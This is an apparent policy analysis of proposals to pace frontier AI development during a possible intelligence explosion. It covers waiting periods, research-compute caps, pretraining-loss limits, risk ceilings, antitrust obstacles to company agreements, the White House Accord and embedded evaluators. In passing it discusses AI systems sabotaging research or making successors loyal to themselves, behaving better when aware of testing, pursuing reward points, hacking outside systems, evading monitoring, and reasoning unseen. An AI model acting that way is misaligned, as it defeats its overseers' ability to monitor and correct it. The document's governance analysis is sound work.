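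The wait also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successor. In August Lifland and colleagues proposed a much longer version, in which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They argued that this would also postpone when an AI could sabotage research or make the next model loyal to itself. If a fault took six months to discover, a nine-month wait, unlike a 60-day one, would usually keep the faulty model out of research.

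### Anthropic's 14 days and its six-week delay

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026), Amodei said the company may lengthen the wait and that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and the newspaper attributes the gap to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time earlier that month.

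Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher, comparing Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Even then, the policy gains only 6 × 14 = 84 days. If research continued during the waits and each new model was one and a half times as useful as the last, as in the earlier example, the gain would be 28 days.

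He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. In his view, a company that is on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, without conditions. But Anthropic could lose its lead if it adopted the longer wait alone. In November Google was perhaps seven weeks behind. If a 60-day wait delays each generation by 20 days, Anthropic would lose a seven-week lead within three generations. With a 14-day wait, that would take more than ten. Gan's race model implies that the rivals would barely slow down in response. However, Häggström wants companies to stop on their own and raise public awareness, which could affect what governments do even if it had no direct effect on rivals.

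Lifland considers the 14 days "non-negligible". He estimates that if Anthropic kept to them throughout takeoff, it would reach full automation of AI research about two weeks later and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about four weeks later. He also thinks the company would gain useful practice. From a first attempt it would learn, for example, how often staff ask for exceptions and whether it can tell which model contributed to a piece of research.

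Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company first wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

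Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two judgments are compatible because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay. The next product may well arrive six weeks late, but the training run will start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

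They also have a strong model to work with already. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes scores that Anthropic published in December for models it hasn't released. The best of them scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2's 179.4. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is smaller, at 4.7 points. The researchers can still use this unreleased model while the next generation is postponed, so the main value of the six weeks is the security and alignment work that Anthropic does in them.

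### Caps on research compute

A company barred from using its newest model for research can still put all its chips into research with an older one. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the chips used for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that no company use more than 15 percent of its compute to make AI more capable.

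A company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and whether the results went into training. It would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit and sort the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human judgment. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, 19 percent on customers, 4 percent on other research and 4 percent on checking for misuse, while about 7 percent is idle. The figures include customer conversations that the company later uses for training, because these also improve its models.

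Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that capping research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent divides research compute by about 4.3. If total compute doubles every six months, it grows by that factor in a little under 13 months, so the company has as much research compute as it would have had about 13 months earlier without the cap.

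This is an upper limit on the delay in Gan's race model, because the company also does some research during those 13 months. In his arrival formula, cutting the share from 50 to 15 percent lengthens takeoff from 18 months to about 25. If the 18 months correspond to a starting share of 64 percent instead, takeoff lasts about 27 months. Gan's formula therefore gives a delay of seven to nine months, compared with Larsen and Dean's twelve. Part of the remaining difference may arise because Gan measures takeoff only from the point when AI has automated coding, and a cap that began in January 2027 could also delay that point.

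The AI Futures Project has now estimated the effects of all the limits discussed so far.

| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 60-to-90-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | About a year |

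The group that made these estimates also favours the cap, so someone with a different model of AI research should repeat the comparison. But the ranking seems plausible, because changing when one training run starts barely affects research, while the cap removes three quarters of the compute used for research.

A company could evade the cap by hiding chips or by labelling capability research as something else. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't define capability research precisely. They count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer, so a company couldn't exempt a project by pointing to its safety benefits. But some valuable alignment research would then have to share the 15 percent with other capability research.

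Lifland and colleagues' August proposal avoids this sorting problem by setting minimum shares instead of a cap. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that did capability research under the safety label would therefore be giving it to its competitors. The two minimums leave at most 5 percent for private capability research, and at that share Gan's formula gives a takeoff of 33 months.

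Cheating weakens a very strict cap more than a moderate one. Suppose a company subject to the 15 percent cap secretly used another 5 percent of its compute for capability research. Under Gan's formula, takeoff would last about 23.5 months instead of 25. If the legal share were the 0.06 percent that Gan's common rule requires, the same 5 percent would shorten takeoff from 69 months to 33. Auditors who can find large violations but not small ones could therefore enforce Larsen and Dean's cap fairly well, but they could hardly enforce Gan's.

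The cap would also let companies sell more computing to customers, though their models would improve more slowly. In Larsen and Dean's example, where research is cut to about 20 percent of compute, the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Companies could spend the extra income on more chips, and a cap set as a percentage would let research grow with the total. To hold the pace constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage.

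Larsen and Dean don't expect a year to be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, and say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan. They also argue that audited figures would be useful under nearly every other limit. For instance, a company that promises to wait 60 days could break the promise by using chips nobody knows about.

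### Limits on how capable a model may be

Some American laws already identify frontier models by their training compute. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. A cap at that level might now do little to slow frontier development, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding the threshold, even if nothing limited its internal research.

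In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a limit on the result of training. Developers would agree on a level of pretraining loss, along with other measurements, and promise not to go below it until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. They would then set the next level. His example of a milestone, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), is a successor to today's practice of monitoring an AI by reading its written reasoning.

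GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model OpenAI used to solve a series of open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further field-changing abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. Cotra, Denain and their colleague calculated that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the rate before 2026, the same steps would have taken one and a half to two and a half years. A limit at 0.70 could therefore start to affect OpenAI early in 2027.

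Pretraining loss has worked as a measure for years, while tests of particular skills become useless once models get nearly everything right. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, which is when a model learns to pursue goals and may become dangerous. A limit on finished models' abilities would apply only after someone had built a model that broke it.

Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful research tool, but has three objections to using it as a limit. The simplest is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table gives some examples from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (机器之心 and Faisal, 2026). Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

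| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models gained more than 10 points in total with almost no change in loss, so a limit on loss wouldn't have reflected their improvement.

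Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily distort the measure. They could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product by changing how the last part of pretraining works, or by training for a goal other than predicting the next piece of text. Customers don't pay for low loss, but a company could look worse on a broad index of abilities only by selling a worse product or lying about its results.

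*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could evade a perplexity limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give every Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick immediately, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

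The remaining objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining may put a smaller pretrained model through much more reinforcement learning, which could make it less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of automated training tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing what people want. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the same later stages of training. In an automated audit, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had a misbehaviour score of 3.19, and scores fell steadily with size to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

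This is weak evidence for Kaplan's conclusion. He calls it preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that someone was testing it and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies only the pretrained model. To find out whether a limit on loss would make AI less safe, Anthropic would have to compare a large model with a smaller one that reached the same ability through extra reinforcement learning.

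Kaplan acknowledges that leaving pretraining unrestricted also carries a danger. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, so better pretraining makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve as well, and on balance considers restricting pretraining alone riskier.

Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but would still welcome the limit. They argue that the limit's failure to cover later training is a reason to add other rules, but doesn't make it harmful. They are less confident that it would slow takeoff for long. Existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter AI despite the limit. They also point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company has complied.

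Mowshowitz notes that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes it hard to set one number for all of them. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily test every company's models on one dataset. Until then, each company could at least promise not to go below a chosen level on its own scale.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a broad capability index, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would cover more of what matters, but each would also give companies another result to dispute. A company can measure loss before reinforcement learning, when changing its plans is still relatively easy.

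### What companies store up under each limit

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost any limit lets companies store up something they can use once the limit ends. A compute overhang is one example. A company under a waiting period has a better model it can't use yet. A company under a compute cap has chips it could move back to research, and one under a limit on loss has better algorithms it hasn't yet used in a large training run.

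How much a company would gain when a limit ended depends on the limit. At the end of a 60-day wait, the company gets a model 60 days newer than the one it was using. If a rule capping research at 15 percent of compute ended, a company that returned to 64 percent would have 4.3 times as much research compute. Under Gan's assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, it would work about twice as fast, but it would still have to do the research.

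A limit on loss could end more abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so after one year a company might be able to train three times as efficiently as when the limit began, and it could use all of that gain in its next run. Rivals could also steal the unused algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms too, but this again requires distinguishing one kind of research from another, which is difficult.

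As with a pause, a sudden jump is likely only if the limit ends all at once. A regulator could instead raise a percentage cap by a few points each month, or lower the permitted loss in small steps.

### Bans and pauses

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, objects that the ban would cover systems that already exist.

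The precursors are included because a ban on superintelligence alone might apply only after somebody had built it, when the law could be impossible to enforce. To stop development earlier, a law has to name abilities that come before superintelligence, and current models already have some abilities that looked distant a few years ago. Lawmakers could answer part of Reason's objection by exempting models that were on sale before a certain date. This would protect existing users while still stopping new models with the same abilities, but it would also favour the companies that already had such models.

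In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would face the problem Amodei describes, because AI already does a large part of the coding for AI research. A ban on any AI contribution would force companies to give up tools they use every day. But a ban only on fully autonomous development would allow development in which people approve each step without understanding it. A waiting period avoids having to define how much human involvement is enough.

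A complete pause is easier to check than most other limits. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, so that any training would be a violation. They intended this to last only until better rules were ready. In December Lifland went further and recommended pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

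Customers' payments would keep the companies in business during such a pause, but alignment research that needs chips would also stop, which is a serious drawback if the delay is meant to make AI safer. A pause could instead move the freed compute to safety research, but inspectors would again have to decide which research counts as safety.

### Limits on danger and limits on delay

Lifland and colleagues' preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly, whereas the rules above restrict what companies do in the hope of reducing it. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and no company could exceed a set limit, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

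The risk allowed by a one percent limit adds up over time and across companies. A company that stayed exactly at the limit would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If three companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe that year would be 30 percent.

Governments also want to limit how much time they lose, usually because a rival country might catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines whether a government can promise both a risk ceiling, which is the highest permitted danger per month, and a development deadline, which is the longest permitted delay. The deadline applies to every stage of development, and in his main example it allows a delay of 12 months. Since takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed in this model, it may last at most 30.

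Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Without safety research, the final AI in Gan's example would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. If they had all of a company's compute and were as productive as Gan's central estimate assumes, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. The table shows how this minimum changes with their productivity.

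| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's estimate | Shortest time to meet the ceiling for the final AI |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 9 months |
| The same | 17 months |
| 57 percent | 30 months |
| Half | 34 months |
| A quarter | 69 months |

Below 57 percent, a government that had made both promises could not keep them under any policy. It would have to accept either more danger or more delay, and it might discover this only when takeoff was well under way.

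Rules that fix how companies use their compute set the length of takeoff but not the level of risk, so they avoid the conflict between a deadline and a risk ceiling. In Gan's race model, a 15 percent cap gives a takeoff of about 25 months whether safety research works well or badly, though the takeoff is more dangerous if it works badly. Under a risk ceiling without a deadline, the danger stays the same and the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The company hardly has to slow down if the research is very productive, but the ceiling could hold up development for years if it is weak.

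Gan also describes a way to keep both promises that comes close to the theoretical minimum. The company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows its original full-speed development path, but later. Because compute quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can repeat that path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and keep using the rest to improve safety.

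This requires safety research to be at most 21 percent more productive than the minimum that any rule requires. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would get over five years, including everything in the first two. A private company could not easily survive two years without customers, so a government would probably have to pay for the plan. If the productivity of safety research matches Gan's central estimate, an initial period of 7.5 months is enough and customers lose only about 4 percent over the five years. Evidence about productivity would therefore save a lot of money and time.

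The order matters because a pause late in takeoff can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. Gan also separates the danger of moving to a more capable model from the danger of having a capable model in use. A pause stops only the first, so, as in his race model, extra months help only if companies use them to make AI safer.

Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and the model has only one company, with no rivals that react to it. The 57 percent threshold therefore illustrates the conflict, and a regulator shouldn't use it as a target.

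A ceiling on risk gives companies an incentive to adopt safer methods, which a compute cap does not. Lifland and colleagues mention algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. A company under a risk ceiling might switch to them to lower its assessed risk and so continue developing its AI. Under a compute cap, the same switch would lose the company nine tenths of the value of its research compute and gain it nothing in return.

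But an assessor would have to distinguish a 1 percent monthly risk from a 3 percent one without any past catastrophes to learn from. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by more than that, and companies would have a strong reason to look for the more lenient one. Lifland and colleagues accept that the rule is vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments because the judgments are subjective. They would start with a pause or with limits on compute, which inspectors can check in a company's records, and introduce the risk ceiling once assessors are better at estimating risk.

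## Agreements and laws that change how companies compete

Most limits on speed would work much better if they applied to every frontier developer. A government could impose such limits, or the companies could agree to them. Many people inside the companies want a way to slow down together, but American competition law makes it risky for rivals to arrange this themselves. Governments could also try to give companies less reason to hurry by changing what they gain from being first.

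### Why companies don't slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would need, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

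The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They have a lot of influence over AI development, but they still have reason to ask a government for help. Pachocki, for example, can slow only OpenAI's research. If he did, OpenAI could lose its position without gaining the world much time, as Gan's model also suggests. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote in a personal comment on the statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines wanted companies to begin designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad version could make things worse.

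In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own and wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

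A company can take only the first step by itself. That step is meant to let outsiders check later promises to go slower, and doesn't slow anything down. Amodei admits that some forms of the second step are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects rivals to follow. But an agreement between rivals to delay better products resembles a cartel's agreement to produce less.

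The US government has treated agreeing to slow innovation as an offence before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled the case that year. The carmakers' delay made the air dirtier, whereas AI companies would say that delaying AI protects the public.

That defence might not help them in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that nobody can defend an agreement under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one competition law expert writes that this case arguably stops the authorities from accepting less competition in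 return for other benefits, such as safety.

Customers can also sue, and if they win, they receive three times their losses. If a court found that an agreement had made a chatbot subscription worth $2 a month less to 30 million people for a year, their losses would total $720 million, and the companies would owe them $2.16 billion.

Customers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Scripps News reported the suit on 21 September in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had published his essay nine days earlier, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within hours, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). Public support for the same idea isn't an agreement to act on it, but it could become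 evidence of one if the companies then changed their plans in similar ways.

### Safer ways to cooperate

The companies' legal risk depends on what they do together. The ratings below are rough judgments, and a real case would depend on its details.

| What the rivals do together | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a law that slows them all | Very low | American law protects joint requests to the government |
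| Share safety research and warnings about attacks | Low | Each company can still compete as hard as before |
| Design common tests for dangerous abilities | Low to moderate | The tests could keep newcomers out |
| Agree not to release models that fail those tests | Moderate to high | This keeps products off the market, though for a specific reason |
| Agree on release dates or a cap on research | High | This directly limits competition |

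The forms of cooperation that would slow takeoff most therefore carry the most legal risk. Even exchanging information can be risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies can hold back more easily if they see each other's progress. But rivals that privately tell each other their release plans risk a lawsuit, so it would be safer for an independent evaluator to publish the information.

Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the public debate suggests. For example, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces competition law, gives similar advisory opinions.

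Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a special exemption for AI, and several of them wanted guidance of this kind. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another argued that the authorities can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But a letter from the Justice Department doesn't stop customers from suing. It would reassure companies enough to design tests together, but probably not enough to delay products worth billions of dollars.

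Two existing laws offer more protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research project owe only the plaintiff's actual losses if they lose a case, so the $2.16 billion in the example would fall to $720 million. However, the act largely excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a slowdown agreement would have to. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defense in court if they were following a voluntary agreement approved by the government. American officials used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Congress wrote it mainly to increase production, so a president who used it to slow an industry could expect a legal challenge.

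Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for pacing. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one. In business, a "moat" is whatever protects a company from competitors. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion.

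A law that limits each company directly would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. Public officials would choose the limit, and companies couldn't drop it when it became expensive. An antitrust exemption would be more flexible, since companies could revise their agreement within days if a new model turned out to be dangerous. The exemption would be easier to justify if officials had to approve each agreement and attend the meetings, and if it expired after a year or so.

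### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because President Donald Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safety controls and audits that the companies accepted. First, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the problems it finds are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the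 other three.

This is a sensible way to find neglected problems, because a manager who ignored a warning would have to hide it from three other groups. On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from auditors might have learned of those warnings sooner.

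But the Accord creates no new legal requirements, and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that laws may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

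The Accord also doesn't limit the speed of research. A company could pass an audit of all its controls while its research speed doubled every three months. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could lead to a common rule. But if they moved from discussing tests to discussing release dates, they would raise the antitrust problem again.

### Evaluators inside the companies

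Suppose a company promises not to use a new model for research until 60 days after training ends. Evaluators with the same access as employees could find the end date in the training records. They could look up which model the researchers' tools used each day, compare those records with the company's total chip use, and question staff about any gaps. Evaluators who saw only what the company chose to show them could do little of this.

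Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR this kind of access. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment. Anthropic can require them to leave some sensitive findings out of what they publish.

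A company's power to redact matters less when an evaluator is checking a promise than it did in METR's heavily redacted study of research speed. Even in that study, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether the conclusions depended on it. With a promised waiting period, the public mainly needs to know whether the company waited, and an evaluator can report that without revealing how the model works.

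In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

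Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of AI evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. The law requires banks to accept these supervisors, and banks that defy them risk heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay AI evaluators. If they earned much less than the company's employees, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the AI industry's backers paid them equally well, they might become like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

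Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it for money or operations. METR also publicly disagreed with the company in November about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, so it doesn't just say what Anthropic wants to hear. But Anthropic allowed that work and could refuse the next request. METR's lack of authority is therefore a stronger objection than its possible bias.

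A law could solve much of this. The government could charge every frontier developer a fee, use the money to hire the evaluators, and bar them from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it. The evaluators would also need the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission. Fifty evaluators at $1 million each per year would cost a company that spends $10 billion a year 0.5% of its budget. Amodei included embedded evaluators among the principles for a federal law in his November essay, so he and Karpf disagree less about the final arrangement than about how much a voluntary version is worth.

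Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry. Siegler says other AI leaders have endorsed the idea. Such a body would prevent companies from each choosing the evaluator or test that suited them best, and would make their results comparable. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts thinks an organisation like this could deal with safety concerns under existing competition law.

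A standards body and embedded evaluators would catch different problems. If the body tested only models about to go on sale, a company could use a dangerous one for its own research for months beforehand. To affect takeoff, the body would have to test models before staff used them, and someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to make sure the body knew about every model. Its members would also need protection from the largest developers, which could otherwise support tests that only they could afford.

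### Publishing discoveries

Evaluators and standards do not reduce the reward for being first. A more ambitious approach is to change how developers compete. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, none could build a secret lead, and in the ideal case of Gan's model, developers would then choose to slow down.

Requiring companies to publish their discoveries would affect the speed of research in two opposite ways. If three companies each made 100 different discoveries a year, each could use all 300, so research would speed up if they kept spending as much on it. But they would have less reason to spend. An expensive test of a new method can pay off because the first company to succeed has the method to itself for a while. A company that had to publish immediately would lose that head start and might not run the test. Publication would therefore be more likely to slow research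 where experiments are expensive and results are easy to copy.

Criminals and hostile governments could also read the papers that companies publish, and some of them could misuse the methods to train models without any safeguards. Companies could instead share discoveries only with each other, under supervision. That would keep the methods away from most criminals, but it would also shut out newcomers, a harm that competition law is supposed to prevent.

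### Sharing the winner's gains

Another way to reduce the prize is to make the winner give part of it away. In a related promise, OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company would stop competing with a careful project with similar values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No outside body enforces the promise, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

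Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a binding agreement would reduce developers' hurry. The table shows how many percentage points another month of delay must take off the danger before one of three racing developers accepts the delay.

| Part of the prize given up | Shared equally among the three developers | Paid to the public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Half | 4.5 | 5.8 |
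| 90 percent | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Sharing half the prize among the developers reduces their impatience more than taxing half of it, because developers that don't win then have more to lose in a disaster. But an agreement to pool profits looks even more like a cartel than an agreement to slow down does, and companies that expect to share the winnings may also compete less for customers. A tax would raise fewer legal problems and leave less wealth with the companies.

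Neither works well if developers are competing for power. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay, and no court could force it to. Companies would have to transfer gains earlier, for example by holding shares in each other from the start. Amazon's and Microsoft's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI don't do this, because they give the two developers no share in each other's success.

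### Merging into one project

If the leading developers merged, the combined project would have no domestic rival to race against and could stop for safety work without losing customers to a competitor. In Gan's model, a single developer chooses the same slow pace that the common rule sets.

A merger would also combine the companies' chips. In Gan's model, a project with three companies' compute that still spent half of it on capability research would finish takeoff in about 12.5 months instead of 18. It would have to cut the research share to about 17 percent to stay at 18 months. Whether a merged project goes slower therefore depends on who runs it. A government that wanted to beat a foreign rival might use the extra chips to go faster.

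A successful merger would give a few people control over the most powerful AI in the country. Customers couldn't turn to another supplier, and researchers who disagreed with the project's methods would have no equally strong laboratory to join. A thief would need to break into only one organisation, although security efforts could also focus on it. A government could reduce the concentration of power by dividing control among several institutions, but it would have to rely on them to disagree when it mattered. A commercial merger would also have to comply with American competition law, which bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

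### Keeping several developers level

Competition authorities could try to keep any one company from getting far ahead of its rivals. They could block mergers between frontier developers, stop a company from buying chips under exclusive contracts, or limit an investor's stakes in several rivals. They could also force a leading company to license its technology. In a 1956 settlement with the US government, the telephone company AT&T agreed to license its existing patents free of charge to nearly all other American companies.

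This would make a decisive strategic advantage less likely and preserve the conditions in Christiano's argument, where rivals quickly copy and sell each improvement. But it could make takeoff shorter, as extra developers do in Gan's model. The model probably overstates that effect, but a regulator can't assume that more equal competition will slow development. More developers also mean more places where weak safeguards could let someone misuse a powerful model. Forcing a leader to share its technology has the same drawback as publication if the recipients are careless.

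Competition cases are also slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024, and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. A takeoff of a year and a half could begin and end before a court ruled on such a case. Authorities can act faster against a proposed merger, because they can ask a court to stop it before it happens.

### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

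Several critics think the leading companies want to slow down because it would help them stay ahead. Trent writes that Amodei's talk of slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf believes Amodei's worries are genuine but come second to his commercial ambitions. He points out that these worries didn't stop Anthropic from preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei supports regulation mainly when it would make competitors adopt Anthropic's existing practices.

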